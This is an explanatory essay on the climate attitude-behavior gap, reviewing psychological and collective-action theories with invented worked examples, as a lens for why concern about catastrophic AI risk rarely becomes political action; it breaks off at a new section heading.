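# The gap between climate concern and climate action as a model for dormant concern about AI

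## What the attitude-behavior gap is and why it is compared with worry about AI

The attitude-behavior gap is the difference between what people say they value or worry about and what they do. Researchers found it in studies of racial prejudice in the 1930s, and it also appears in diet, exercise, volunteering and politics. Its best-known case today is the environment. Many people call climate change a grave threat but still drive to work, fly on holiday and vote on other issues. Many writers call this the value-action gap. Hot or Cool's *Attitude-Behavior Gap*, an encyclopedia entry from a sustainability think tank, lists several other names. It also includes the shorthand "30:3" from research on shopping, which refers to the 30% of consumers who intend to buy ethical goods and the 3% who do.

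There seems to be a similar gap between concern and action on AI. Many people tell pollsters that AI worries them, yet their worry has little political influence. Part of it is about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Climate researchers have spent decades measuring the climate gap, explaining it and trying to close it, so their work is the obvious place to look for help. It is less clear how much of that work applies to AI, because people worried about the climate can at least turn down their heating, while people worried about AI have no equally obvious step to take.

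### Attitude, concern, salience, intention, behavior

*Mind the Gap* (Kollmuss and Agyeman, 2002), a review of why people do or do not act on environmental problems, defines an attitude as an enduring positive or negative feeling about a person, object or issue. Concern is how serious a person says a problem is when asked. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight a person gives it relative to other issues, for instance when voting. An intention is a person's stated plan to do a particular thing, and behavior is what the person then does.

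Anyone can be high on one of these and low on the next. Ruth, a hypothetical nurse, has detested chewing gum on pavements for years but considers it a trivial problem, so she has a strong attitude and little concern. She rates the seriousness of climate change 9 out of 10, but when a pollster asks her to name the country's biggest problem, without giving her a list, she says hospital waiting times, then rents, and doesn't mention the climate. Climate change therefore has low salience for her despite her high concern. She thinks about waiting times every day and they decide her vote, but she doesn't intend to do anything more about them. She fully intends to write to the council about the bus route it cut last spring, but by November she still hasn't started the letter.

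Ruth's concern about the climate is an example of dormant concern, which people state when asked but which shows little in their attention, votes or actions. The term applies whether or not she means it.

Confusing concern with salience can reverse the conclusion drawn from a survey. Kollmuss and Agyeman describe work by Diekmann and Franzen, who used data from two cross-country surveys. People in poorer countries ranked the environment low among the most pressing problems, but when asked how severe each problem was, they rated it high, as people in rich countries did. Kollmuss and Agyeman attribute the low ranking to scarce economic resources, not a lack of concern. A single poll number on climate or AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether people were asked to rank problems or to rate their severity.

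### LaPiere, Wicker and the value-action gap

Between 1930 and 1932 the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong anti-Chinese prejudice. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from Goethe University Frankfurt, reports that they visited 67 hotels, auto camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafes, and that only one place, an auto camp, turned them away. Six months later LaPiere asked the establishments by letter whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. Another 128 establishments that the party had never visited gave similar answers, with 113 refusals, so the visits probably did not shape the replies.

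People in LaPiere's study behaved better than they said they would, whereas people do less about climate change than their stated concern would suggest. LaPiere's gap also has several ordinary explanations. The owner may have answered the letter, while a clerk or waiter had served the guests. LaPiere asked in the letter about Chinese people in general, but the guests were a charming, well-dressed couple who spoke unaccented English and were usually accompanied by LaPiere, a white American. However, 31 establishments served them when he was not there. He also asked what the owner would do, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude.

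LaPiere compared totals, but most later researchers used a correlation to test whether people with stronger attitudes act more than people with weaker ones. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. Suppose a survey covers 400 people, and half of the 400 worry about air pollution and half of the 400 cycle to work. If 115 of the cyclists worry and 85 do not, r is 0.15. If the cyclists and the worriers are the same 200 people, r is 1. The square of r is the share of variance the two measures have in common, so when r is 0.15, worry and cycling share about 2% of their variance.

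In a 1969 review of 42 studies, the psychologist Allan Wicker found that the correlation between attitudes and behavior was typically 0.15. Correlations above 0.30 were rare (Armitage and Christian, 2003, *From Attitudes to Behaviour*), though a few reached 0.60 (Frymier and Nadler, 2017, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*). Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to have little or no relation to behavior than a close one.

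The correlation coefficient r doesn't measure how much people act. If each person cycled one day a year for every point of concern, r would be 1, but traffic would hardly change. A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Kollmuss and Agyeman mention a study by Diekmann and Preisendörfer in which people who cared more about the environment also drove more. Their concern presumably didn't cause the driving, since richer and better educated people were both more aware of environmental problems and more mobile.

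Wicker's review started a dispute, and according to Frymier and Nadler, researchers moved from asking whether attitudes predict behavior to asking when they do. The answer depends partly on how specifically the attitude is measured. Davidson and Jaccard followed 244 women for two years and recorded who used birth control pills. The women's attitude toward birth control in general correlated 0.08 with their use of the pill, while their attitude toward using the pill in the next two years correlated 0.57. On this evidence, a poll of how worried people are about "climate change" or "AI" should be a poor predictor of any specific action, even if every respondent is sincere.

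In *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (1995), Kraus pooled 88 studies and found that attitudes substantially predict later behavior, a more optimistic conclusion than Wicker's. But the correlations were higher in studies that relied on people's own reports of what they had done, which are weaker evidence than measures of actual behavior. Schuman and Johnson's 1976 review, *Attitudes and behavior*, had already taken a position in between, which still seems the fairest reading. They found links large enough to suggest real causes at work, but too small for survey answers to substitute for measuring behavior.

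Environmental campaigners had meanwhile worked from a simpler model, in which knowledge leads to concern and concern leads to action. Kollmuss and Agyeman write that research in the 1970s soon showed that this model mostly failed, yet the British government was still launching campaigns based on it in 1998. A year later Blake, who had studied a community sustainability project in Huntingdonshire, England, described a "value-action gap" and attributed it to three kinds of barrier. Individual barriers are competing attitudes and temperament. Responsibility barriers arise when people feel they cannot influence a problem, feel they should not have to, or do not trust the institutions asking for their help. Practical barriers include lack of time, money and information.

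Blake thought individual barriers mattered most for people with little environmental concern. Kollmuss and Agyeman disagreed, citing their own behavior. Both were strongly concerned about the environment, yet they flew from the United States to Europe every year to see their families. Their 2002 diagram groups knowledge, values, attitudes and emotion into one "pro-environmental consciousness" and places barriers between it and behavior. The largest barrier in the diagram is old habit. They drew it large partly because the box had to block three arrows, and partly because they believed other researchers had overlooked habit. They did not think any single diagram could include everything that shapes behavior.

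### Acts at home and acts in public

Private-sphere behavior means acts in one's own life that directly change one's contribution to a problem, such as using less energy. Public-sphere behavior means acts meant to change policy, institutions or other people, such as voting, donating, writing to a representative or protesting. Kollmuss and Agyeman make nearly the same distinction, between direct and indirect action, and say they deal mostly with direct action. Most of the climate literature also deals mostly with direct action, such as recycling, household electricity use and shopping.

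People who campaign for the environment don't necessarily change their private habits. Chawla interviewed committed environmental professionals in the United States and Norway about what had formed them, but Kollmuss and Agyeman note that their activism doesn't prove they recycled or drove less. Attitudes may also affect support for public policy more than private behavior. Diekmann and Preisendörfer found that environmentally aware people were reluctant to make large sacrifices in their own lives but seemed more willing to accept higher fuel taxes or stricter building codes.

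Acceptance takes little effort, and a similar gap appears in public life. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, an overwhelming majority of Swiss people opposed nuclear energy, but a ten-year halt to new reactors passed only narrowly when it later came to a vote. Kollmuss and Agyeman attribute this to attitudes changing over time. A poll taken after an alarming incident may therefore be a poor guide to a later vote on AI.

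This distinction matters a great deal for AI because people can do very little in the private sphere to reduce its risks. A driver who gives up a car removes that car's emissions, however small a share of the total, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription slightly reduces one company's revenue and leaves the next model about as dangerous as it would have been. Some people do have private options, such as an engineer who can turn down a job building advanced systems, but almost everyone else who wants to reduce catastrophic AI risk has to act through governments, companies or other people. An experiment that cut household electricity use therefore has no close counterpart in AI, but an experiment on letters to politicians might.

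One early study, published by Regan and Fazio in 1977, did measure public-sphere acts. During a housing shortage at Cornell University, many first-year students slept on cots in dormitory lounges, while others went straight into permanent rooms and only heard about the problem. Regan and Fazio asked both groups for their views and offered them six ways to act, including signing a petition, collecting signatures and writing to the housing office. Frymier and Nadler report that the two groups held similar attitudes, but the students on cots were more willing to act. Most people who worry about AI catastrophe are like the students in permanent rooms. They have read or heard about the danger, but nobody has lived through it.

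### Real but blocked, or a survey answer

The main purpose of comparing concern about AI with concern about climate is to learn whether people are really worried about AI but something keeps them from acting, or whether their concern is little more than a survey answer.

If concern is blocked, people mean what they say but something stops them from acting. They may lack perceived behavioral control, the sense that they can carry out a particular act. They may lack collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can achieve its aim. Social norms, meaning what they believe others do or expect of them, may also hold them back. For example, a person who thinks that nobody else writes to politicians about AI will feel odd doing it. *The Belief–Action Gap in Environmental Psychology* (2022), a review chapter, argues that a gap is to be expected, and is no sign of irrationality, once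 one accounts for such obstacles, poor measurement, and people's ignorance of what their own acts achieve. The psychologist Gregory Maio goes further in *Why the famous value-action gap is smaller than you think* (2011), complaining that campaigners believe in an unbridgeable gap despite extensive evidence that values motivate behavior.

One explanation for the gap is that survey answers measure attitudes poorly. It goes back to LaPiere, who warned that a questionnaire obtains only "a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation". *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) interprets LaPiere's finding as a gap between people's true attitudes, meaning their tendency to act in a certain way, and what they wrote on a form, rather than between attitudes and behavior. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) holds that researchers can infer attitudes only from behavior,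 which would make a gap between the two nearly meaningless. Respondents may also overstate their environmental concern because, as Hot or Cool observes, people now feel they ought to have it. Survey answers about AI could be even less reliable, since some respondents may first consider human extinction when a pollster asks about it.

The psychologist Florian Kaiser and colleagues treat saying that one cares as easy and changing one's life as hard. On this view, a person can be entirely sincere and still not care enough to change how they live.

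Experiments can help distinguish people whose concern is real but blocked from people who are indifferent. Another poll will not, because people in either group can tick "very concerned". If concern is real but blocked, removing the right obstacle should lead people to act. If people only express concern when asked, few will act even when the action is easy and useful. A failed experiment is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the researchers may have removed the wrong obstacle.

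Experimenters often report their results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the averages of a treated and an untreated group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average). For example, if untreated households use an average of 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and households that received a letter about saving energy use 9.2, then d is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2. If usage follows a bell curve, about 58% of the households that received the letter use less than the untreated average, compared with 50% if the letter had no effect. If the letters were assigned at random, the difference is also evidence about what caused it, unlike a correlation between worry and electricity use.

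## How theories of individual behavior explain the gap

Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several theories of why people act on an attitude in some cases and not in others. Four have shaped much of the research on environmental behavior: the theory of planned behavior, value-belief-norm theory, the low-cost hypothesis and the Campbell paradigm. They disagree about whether anything in particular stops worried people from acting and, if so, what it is.

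### The theory of planned behavior

The psychologist Icek Ajzen introduced the theory of planned behavior in 1985. It extends the theory of reasoned action, which he developed with Martin Fishbein, by adding people's sense of whether they can act.

The theory starts with a person's beliefs about one act, such as changing electricity supplier. Beliefs about the act's consequences form an attitude toward it. Beliefs about other people's behavior and expectations form a social norm, which Ajzen calls a subjective norm. Beliefs about what would help or hinder the act form perceived behavioral control. Ajzen weighted each belief by a matching value, as Hagger and Hamilton (2025) explain in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*. For example, a researcher can score an attitude by multiplying how likely a person thinks each outcome is by how good or bad they would find it, then adding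 up the results.

Attitude, norm and control then combine into an intention, which Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, treats as a sign of how hard people are willing to try:

Intention = (w₁ × attitude) + (w₂ × social norm) + (w₃ × perceived behavioral control)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each part counts. They differ from one act to another, and researchers estimate them from survey data. The intention leads to the act if the person actually has control over it. Since actual control is hard to measure, most researchers use perceived control instead.

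Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical nurse who rates the seriousness of climate change 9 out of 10, is considering switching to a green electricity tariff and giving up her car. The numbers that follow are invented, and she values each outcome on a scale from -3 to 3. Ruth thinks it 80% likely that the tariff will cut emissions, which she values at 3, and 90% likely that it will raise her bill slightly, which she values at -1. Her attitude toward switching is 0.8 × 3 - 0.9 × 1, or 1.5. She is certain that giving up the car would cut emissions, but 90% sure that it would add an hour to her journey home after a night shift, which she values at -3. Her attitude toward giving up the car is therefore 1 × 3 - 0.9 × 3, or 0.3.

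| | Weight | Green tariff | Giving up the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the act | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Social norm | 0.2 | 0.5 | -1.0 |
| Perceived behavioral control | 0.4 | 2.5 | -2.0 |
| Intention (weighted sum) | | 1.7 | -0.9 |

Ruth is equally worried about the climate in both columns. She intends to switch tariff because it takes ten minutes online and a colleague has done it. She doesn't intend to give up the car, because her mother relies on her for lifts and no bus runs when her shift ends. If a campaign raised her attitude toward living without a car to the maximum of 3, her intention would reach only 0.2. A night bus that raised her perceived control from -2 to 2 would by itself bring her intention to 0.7.

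Control matters again after Ruth decides to act. Armitage and Conner point out in their review of the theory that personal and environmental barriers partly determine whether a person carries out an intention, however strong it is. In 2022, Hagger and colleagues combined 39 tests across ten health behaviors and found that people who felt in control were more likely to do what they intended. Ajzen had also expected control to strengthen the effect of attitudes and norms on intentions, but those effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

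### Matching the attitude to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein also proposed the compatibility principle, which holds that an attitude predicts an act well only if the researcher measures both at the same level of detail. The two measures should match in action (switching), target (an electricity tariff), context (at home) and time (in the next three months). The question "How serious a problem is climate change?" doesn't match Ruth's tariff switch on any of the four. Davidson and Jaccard's study of birth control pills showed how much matching the measures can matter.

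Researchers learn less about why people act when their questions match the behavior more closely. For example, asking a woman about using the pill in the next two years is close to asking her what she plans to do.

The principle also works in the other direction, because a general attitude should predict a broad set of acts better than it predicts any one of them. Each act has its own local causes, such as Ruth's missing bus, and these partly cancel out when a researcher adds up many acts. If a general attitude correlates r with each of n acts, and the acts correlate c with one another, then its correlation with their total is:

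r × √n / √(1 + (n - 1) × c)

If a researcher counts 20 acts, and r is 0.25 and c is 0.10 (again invented numbers), the attitude shares about 6% of its variance with any single act but about 43% with the total, a correlation of 0.66. This increase comes entirely from counting more acts, without anyone becoming greener.

So a poll on climate concern may reveal quite a lot about how green someone's life is overall, even though it is a poor guide to any one act. But a person can score well on a list of 20 acts by doing the 15 that hardly affect emissions. The principle that better-matched measures give better predictions has also been tested less than its fame suggests. Hagger and Hamilton report that individual studies support it, but that earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) of planned behavior in health had not checked it.

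### How well the theory predicts, and the call to retire it

In 2011 McEachan and colleagues pooled 237 tests of the theory of planned behavior, in which researchers measured people's attitudes, norms, perceived control and intentions first and their health behavior later. The theory explained 19.3% of the variance in behavior, and intention was the strongest predictor. The theory predicted behavior less well over longer periods, among people who weren't university students, and when researchers measured behavior objectively instead of asking people what they had done.

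The figures are lower for saving energy. Carrus, Tiberio and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, found an average correlation of 0.30 between intention and behavior across 16 samples, which means intention explained 9% of the variance in behavior. The correlation was 0.42 among students and 0.27 among everyone else.

The average correlation for attitudes was 0.48, higher than for intentions, but many of the attitude studies had measured only what people intended to do, so they compared one survey answer with another. Attitudes correlated 0.57 with intentions and 0.31 with the behavior people reported. For actual behavior the estimate was 0.34, which wasn't statistically significant. The plausible range ran from -0.10 to 0.67, and too few studies had measured actual behavior to tell whether attitudes affect it.

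In 2014 the psychologists Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares called for the theory's retirement. They thought its main problem was that some of its claims were false, rather than the low share of variance it explains. They did agree that it explains little about people who form an intention and then fail to act. For example, Ajzen had assumed that everything else about a person, such as age or income, affects behavior only through attitude, norm, control and intention. Yet age, income, health, surroundings and habit still predict how much people exercise after researchers account for all four.

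Critics of the theory of planned behavior also pointed to experiments, including one that Sniehotta published in 2009. Sniehotta randomly assigned students to receive different messages about their university's sports facilities, then checked attendance records. A message about the benefits of going improved students' attitudes, but not their intentions or attendance. A message about what other people thought strengthened the perceived norm and students' intentions, but not attendance. A third message, about obstacles, affected attendance without changing perceived control or intention. These results are close to the opposite of what the theory predicts.

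In *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well*, Ajzen (2015) blamed failed interventions on flaws in how the theory was applied. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, similarly defended the theory, arguing that it is a model for predicting and explaining behavior, so it is no great failing that it gives few instructions for changing a belief.

The defense works for experiments in which the message didn't change the belief it targeted. It works less well for Sniehotta's second message, which did strengthen intentions, although perhaps by too little to affect what students did. And if researchers can always blame a failure on poor application, no experiment can count against the theory.

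Researchers have not retired the theory of planned behaviour. The journal's editor, Martin Hagger, asked ten leading researchers to comment and reported much affection for the theory in *The TPB will always be with us*. Conner (2014) wanted to add to it in *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour*. Ajzen has since helped develop a successor that gives people's goals a larger part. Bamberg, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested this successor in *The theory of reasoned goal pursuit* on people avoiding single-use plastic packaging. The original theory seems most useful for explaining the climate gap as a list of things that a concerned person may lack. It provides much weaker evidence that supplying one of them would get the person to act.

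### Value-belief-norm theory

Ajzen's theory does not include conscience as a separate factor. In value-belief-norm theory, which Paul Stern and colleagues published in 1999, people protect the environment because they feel a duty to. Psychologists call this duty a personal norm, to distinguish it from a social norm.

The theory describes a chain that begins with what a person values, which may be their own welfare, other people, or nature for its own sake. These values shape the person's general view of how humans affect the environment. Someone who holds that view is more likely to see that a particular problem threatens something they value, and then to accept that their own acts contribute to it or could help. They feel a duty only after accepting this, and the duty leads them to act. Vieira, Castro and Souza (2023), in *Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate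 change*, summarize the central idea as a personal norm activated by a threat to something valuable.

The chain can break at any link. Ruth cares about nature and is sure that emissions harm it, but she holds the hospital responsible for her driving because her shifts end when no buses are running. She therefore feels no duty to give up the car. She does feel guilty about wasting food, for which she blames only herself. The responsibility barriers Blake described in Huntingdonshire were of this kind.

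Carrus and colleagues found that environmental values correlated at 0.27 with saving energy or intending to, and awareness of the consequences of one's behavior correlated at 0.33. Belief in climate change correlated at 0.22, though the difference from awareness could be due to chance. Each of these accounts for between 5% and 11% of the variance. The low correlation for values is consistent with the theory, which puts values at the start of the chain and has them affect behavior only through the later steps. Emotions such as guilt and pride had a much higher correlation, 0.53, which fits the idea that conscience matters, but that figure comes from only eight samples.

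Any theory that starts from values and beliefs faces the difficulty that most people who answer these surveys already hold them. Vieira and colleagues surveyed 937 people in Portugal, recruited mostly online. Average agreement with "I am concerned about global climate change" was 4.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern that varies so little from person to person can't explain much of the difference in what people do. Carrus and colleagues speculate that this is why values predicted so little.

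Most of the evidence is also correlational, and people may work out what they feel obliged to do partly from what they already do. Someone who has recycled for years probably feels a stronger duty to recycle than someone whose building has no recycling bins. The chain leaves out cost, although most people would mention it first if asked why they still drive.

### The low-cost hypothesis

The sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer's low-cost hypothesis is that the more expensive, time-consuming or inconvenient an act is, the less environmental concern affects whether people do it. Concern should therefore help explain who recycles, but not who gives up flying. They tested the hypothesis in *Green and Greenback* (2003) on a random sample of 2,307 people in Germany, and the results supported it.

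The Portuguese survey gives a mixed picture. People with stronger environmental attitudes said they reused more, saved more energy and water and ate fewer animal products, but they didn't report driving less. That is what the hypothesis predicts. However, they did report flying less, which many people would consider a sacrifice. (It is no sacrifice at all for someone who had no reason to fly, and a survey of habits can't easily separate the two.)

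Researchers can set the cost directly in an experiment. In *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*, Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2022) had 1,536 people make 25 choices each. Most participants could take a bonus of between 20 cents and a dollar, which usually came with carbon dioxide emissions of up to about 20 pounds, or refuse it and cause no emissions. The emissions were real, because the researchers bought and retired European emission certificates depending on what people chose. For each person, one randomly drawn choice determined the payment.

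People with greener attitudes refused the bonus more often, whatever its size, but the difference between them and other people shrank as the bonus grew. Attitudes also mattered more when refusing prevented more emissions. This second result is not part of the low-cost hypothesis, and it is a problem for climate campaigners because almost nothing one household does has a visible effect on the climate.

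The largest bonus was only a dollar, or ten Swiss francs for a group of students in Switzerland, so the result may not extend to decisions as large as giving up a car. Still, if concern loses some of its influence between 20 cents and a dollar, it would be surprising if it regained that influence at several thousand dollars. Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) also used real money in *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations*, and the gap they describe appears where acting is expensive.

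Wyss and colleagues focused on self-control. They estimated that, among people with strong environmental attitudes, those with high self-control refused the bonus 41% of the time and those with low self-control 30%. When self-control was very low, attitudes no longer predicted behavior. It looks as if the temptation of immediate money stopped people from acting on real concern. But people who differ in self-control also differ in many other ways. Petrova (2026), in *Willpower is linked to eco-friendly habits*, reports newer research in which people with more self-control generally behaved more sustainably, but short-term changes in a person's self-control didn't directly change their behavior. Teaching people willpower is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

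### The Campbell paradigm

In the 1960s the psychologist Donald Campbell suggested that people show how much they care about something by how much they will put up with for it. Florian Kaiser and colleagues revived the idea in 2010 and named it the Campbell paradigm. They argue that the gap may be much smaller than it seems, because researchers tend to compare something very easy, such as ticking "very concerned", with something hard, such as selling the car. In *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude* (2021), Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke propose that ignoring how difficult acts are may be one source of the gap.

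Think of a mathematics test. A pupil who can add but can't integrate doesn't have an "addition-integration gap". The second task is harder, and a single level of ability explains both results. Campbell first assumed a strict order, in which anyone who does a hard act also does every easier one. Real people are less tidy than that, so Kaiser and colleagues adopted the Rasch model, which comes from ability testing and gives only the probability of each act:

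ln(p / (1 - p)) = attitude - difficulty

Here p is the probability that a person does the act, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is the log-odds. If a person's attitude equals the difficulty of the act, the log-odds are zero and the probability is 50%. Difficulty includes money, time, effort and other people's disapproval.

Suppose Ruth's attitude is 1.5. Her neighbor Colin, who cares less, has an attitude of 0, and Ines, who runs the local climate group, has an attitude of 3.5. The acts are in order of difficulty, and the numbers are again invented.

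| Act (difficulty) | Colin (0) | Ruth (1.5) | Ines (3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off the lights (-3) | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| Switching to a green tariff (0.5) | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| Giving up meat (2) | 12% | 38% | 82% |
| Giving up the car (4.5) | 1% | 5% | 27% |

Ruth will almost certainly turn off the lights, will probably switch tariff, and will very probably keep her car. Even Ines most likely drives. Ruth's concern about the climate is as sincere when she keeps the car as when she turns off the lights.

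Vieira and colleagues reported averages consistent with such an order. On a scale from 1 (rarely) to 5 (very often), their very concerned respondents averaged 4.72 for turning off the lights, 4.48 for sorting waste for recycling, 3.42 for eating less meat, and 3.06 for walking or cycling instead of driving. A researcher would find hardly any gap in this group by asking only about lights, but a large one by asking only about driving. Averages alone don't prove that one attitude lies behind all the answers, because they don't show whether the people who walk or cycle are also the ones who turn off the lights.

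The table also helps clarify a dispute between Kaiser and the supporters of the low-cost hypothesis. The difference in attitude between Colin and Ruth multiplies the odds of every act by about 4.5. But it adds 35 percentage points to the chance of switching tariff and only 4 to the chance of giving up the car. Concern can therefore appear to matter less when acts are difficult, even if its effect on the odds never changes. The same difference in attitude also adds only 4 points to the chance of turning off the lights, because nearly everybody does that anyway.

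To choose between the two theories, researchers have to leave out such extremes or work with odds. Kaiser and Schultz studied 3,338 people and left out acts that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of them did. According to *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, they found that attitudes correlated 0.54 with behavior, however hard the acts were. Wyss and colleagues worked with odds and found that attitudes lost influence as the bonus rose. The dispute is still open, but it has limited bearing on the gap because both sides expect few people to do the hard things.

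Campbell worried that the idea was circular. If researchers infer from Ruth's recycling that she cares about the environment, they can't then use her caring to explain the recycling. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, answer that researchers should measure the attitude with one set of responses and predict a different set. They tried this on the 1984 US presidential election, using 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale that people had given before the vote. A single attitude score explained 72% of the variance in how people later said they had voted. With that score, the researchers could tell a Reagan voter from a Mondale voter 87% of the time, compared with 58% without it.

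That is far more than the 19.3% for planned behavior in health, but the two figures aren't comparable. The questions were about the candidates on the ballot, so the compatibility principle predicts a close match between answers and votes. Voting for Reagan also took the same effort as voting for Mondale, so the election is weak evidence about whether people act on their attitudes when doing so takes more effort. Separate scores for each candidate fit the data better than a single score.

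Kaiser also objects to judging attitudes by how much of the variance in behavior they explain. In *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*, Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025) point out that people do the same thing for different reasons. If one neighbor cycles for the climate, another for her knees and a third because he lost his license, climate concern will explain little of the variance in who cycles, even though it is the first neighbor's reason for cycling.

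Kaiser also objects to Ajzen's theory. Kaiser and colleagues (2023) found that they could infer a person's environmental attitude equally from expressions of approval, perceived expectations, intentions and reports of past behavior. They therefore doubt that the usual questionnaires measure attitude, norm, control and intention as separate things. If they are right, a high correlation between attitude and intention mostly shows that researchers have measured the same thing twice.

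Under the Campbell paradigm, an increase in action after an experiment removes an obstacle is not enough to show that the obstacle was blocking real concern. People who care little may also become more likely to act. Suppose a night bus lowers the difficulty of giving up a car from 4.5 to 2. Ruth's chance of doing so rises from 5% to 38%, but Colin's also rises, from 1% to 12%, though he never claimed to care much. Researchers therefore also need to know whether concerned people responded more than others did.

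Raising concern should also work, since it makes every act on the list more likely. Henn and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed earlier data and found that a change in attitude did increase the frequency of various green acts, but only by 3.5% on average.

### Habits and circumstances

The weakest assumption in the Campbell paradigm is that an act is about equally hard for everyone in a society. Kaiser and Wilson accept that researchers have to check this each time. Giving up a car is much harder for Ruth, who has no bus, than for an office worker who lives beside a tram stop. A researcher who treats it as equally hard for both will underestimate Ruth's concern.

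Habit causes a similar problem for all four theories. Ruth picks up the keys each evening without weighing her beliefs about driving or consulting her conscience. Kollmuss and Agyeman made old habit the largest barrier in their diagram, and critics of Ajzen's theory point out that knowing the strength of a habit regularly improves on predictions made from intentions alone. The effort of breaking a habit could count as part of an act's difficulty, but that effort depends on what each person has done before.

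Circumstances also affect how much people's beliefs matter to them. *The most difficult thing in the world* (Kim and Sherman, 2025), a review of research on culture and social class, reports that belief in climate change predicts action more strongly in individualistic countries than in collectivistic ones. Within the United States, the link is stronger among people who are richer, better educated, or less religious. Kim and Sherman think the common cause is a general sense of control over one's life, which is broader than Ajzen's control over a single act. When researchers reminded people of lower social status of times they had been in control of something unrelated to the environment, those people became more likely to act on their climate beliefs.

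People who feel less in control may still do as much for the environment, but they rely more on other reasons to act, such as what those around them do, trust in their government or a religious duty to look after creation. Kim and Sherman note that collectivism is associated with greater support for environmental protection. They also note that richer people are more likely to act on their beliefs but still produce more greenhouse gas than poorer people.

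## How theories of collective action explain the gap

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that one should expect inaction from a large group, even if every member badly wants the result. Most social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, so they thought only inaction needed explaining. If Olson was right, it is unsurprising that millions of people worry about the climate and do little, and researchers need to explain instead why a few turn up to meetings.

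### The free-rider argument

A stable climate is a public good, which means nobody can stop people who did nothing to secure it from enjoying it. A free rider is someone who enjoys such a good and leaves the work to others.

Suppose a campaign asks Ruth to spend an evening collecting signatures for a law to cut emissions. (All the numbers are again invented.) The law would be worth £500 to her over her lifetime. The chance that her evening decides whether it passes is one in a million, and she would pay £20 to stay at home after a long shift. Her expected gain is the chance multiplied by the stake:

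0.000001 × £500 = £0.0005

Suppose a law would be worth £500 to someone, and spending an evening supporting it would cost her £20 and raise its chance of passing by one in a million. Her expected gain from that evening is a twentieth of a penny. She would get the £500 anyway if the law passed without her, and would lose the evening if it failed despite her help, so she should stay at home. More worry would hardly change that, because the law would have to be worth £20 million to her before the evening broke even.

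If everyone thought like this, the law would fail, which is Olson's point. Suppose 100,000 people each gave up an evening, for a total of £2 million worth of their time. If that was enough to pass the law, a country of 60 million people would gain £30 billion. Everyone would be better off, but each of them would do better still by leaving the work to the other 99,999.

All of this can be true without Ruth being insincere, weak-willed or mistaken. She can tell a pollster that climate change is a 9 out of 10 problem, because saying so takes no effort, and then sensibly do nothing.

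Olson thought large groups could overcome the free-rider problem with selective incentives, which reward only those who take part or punish those who don't. A farmers' organization can give market information only to its members, and a union can make membership compulsory if the law allows it. But the civil rights, antiwar and environmental movements had few such rewards to offer and still grew large. Olson's argument explains why most people don't take part much better than it explains why some do.

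### Caring about other people, and enjoying the evening

So far Ruth has counted only what the law does for her. Suppose it is worth £500 to each of the country's 60 million people, and she values a pound for a stranger as much as a penny for herself. Other people's gains are then worth £300 million to her, and a one-in-a-million chance of securing them is worth £300, so she should go. Even much less concern for strangers would be enough, since the evening is worth its cost if she values a stranger's pound at more than about a fifteenth of a penny.

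Ruth might also go because she likes the people. Ines, who runs the local climate group, holds its meetings in a pub, and Ruth values the company at £25.

| What Ruth counts | Expected gain from the law | Reward for taking part | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own gain | £0.0005 | £0 | £20 | -£20 |
| Strangers' gains too, at 1% of her own | £300 | £0 | £20 | £280 |
| Only her own gain, plus good company | £0.0005 | £25 | £20 | £5 |

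The size of the country may matter little to an altruist. If the population doubles, one person's chance of deciding the outcome may roughly halve, but twice as many people benefit, so the expected benefit stays about the same. For a given population, though, the chance matters a great deal. If it is one in 100 million, Ruth's £300 falls to £3 and she should stay at home after all. She has no good way to tell which figure is closer to the truth, and someone worried about an AI catastrophe has even less evidence to judge by. An altruist also has to compare the campaign with other uses of the evening, such as visiting a lonely neighbor, which has a small but nearly certain benefit.

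Rewards for taking part work differently. The £25 has nothing to do with the law, so Colin, who cares less about the climate, might come along for the same reason, while a very worried person who hates meetings stays away. If people go to meetings mostly for the company, concern will be a poor guide to who attends. But this explanation can account for anything, because whenever somebody acts, a researcher can say that the person must have enjoyed it. The claim is useful only if the researcher measures enjoyment separately from the action.

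Countries face Ruth's problem too, since each benefits from the others' emission cuts. *What Determines Climate Policy Preferences if Reducing Greenhouse-Gas Emissions Is a Global Public Good?* applies the same reasoning to public opinion in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the reasoning holds, people will support climate policy more when they expect large, early benefits and low costs, and when they think their own country's contribution will make a difference. The surveys supported the predictions about expected benefits and costs, although respondents could favor a policy without giving up an evening for it.

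### The collective interest model

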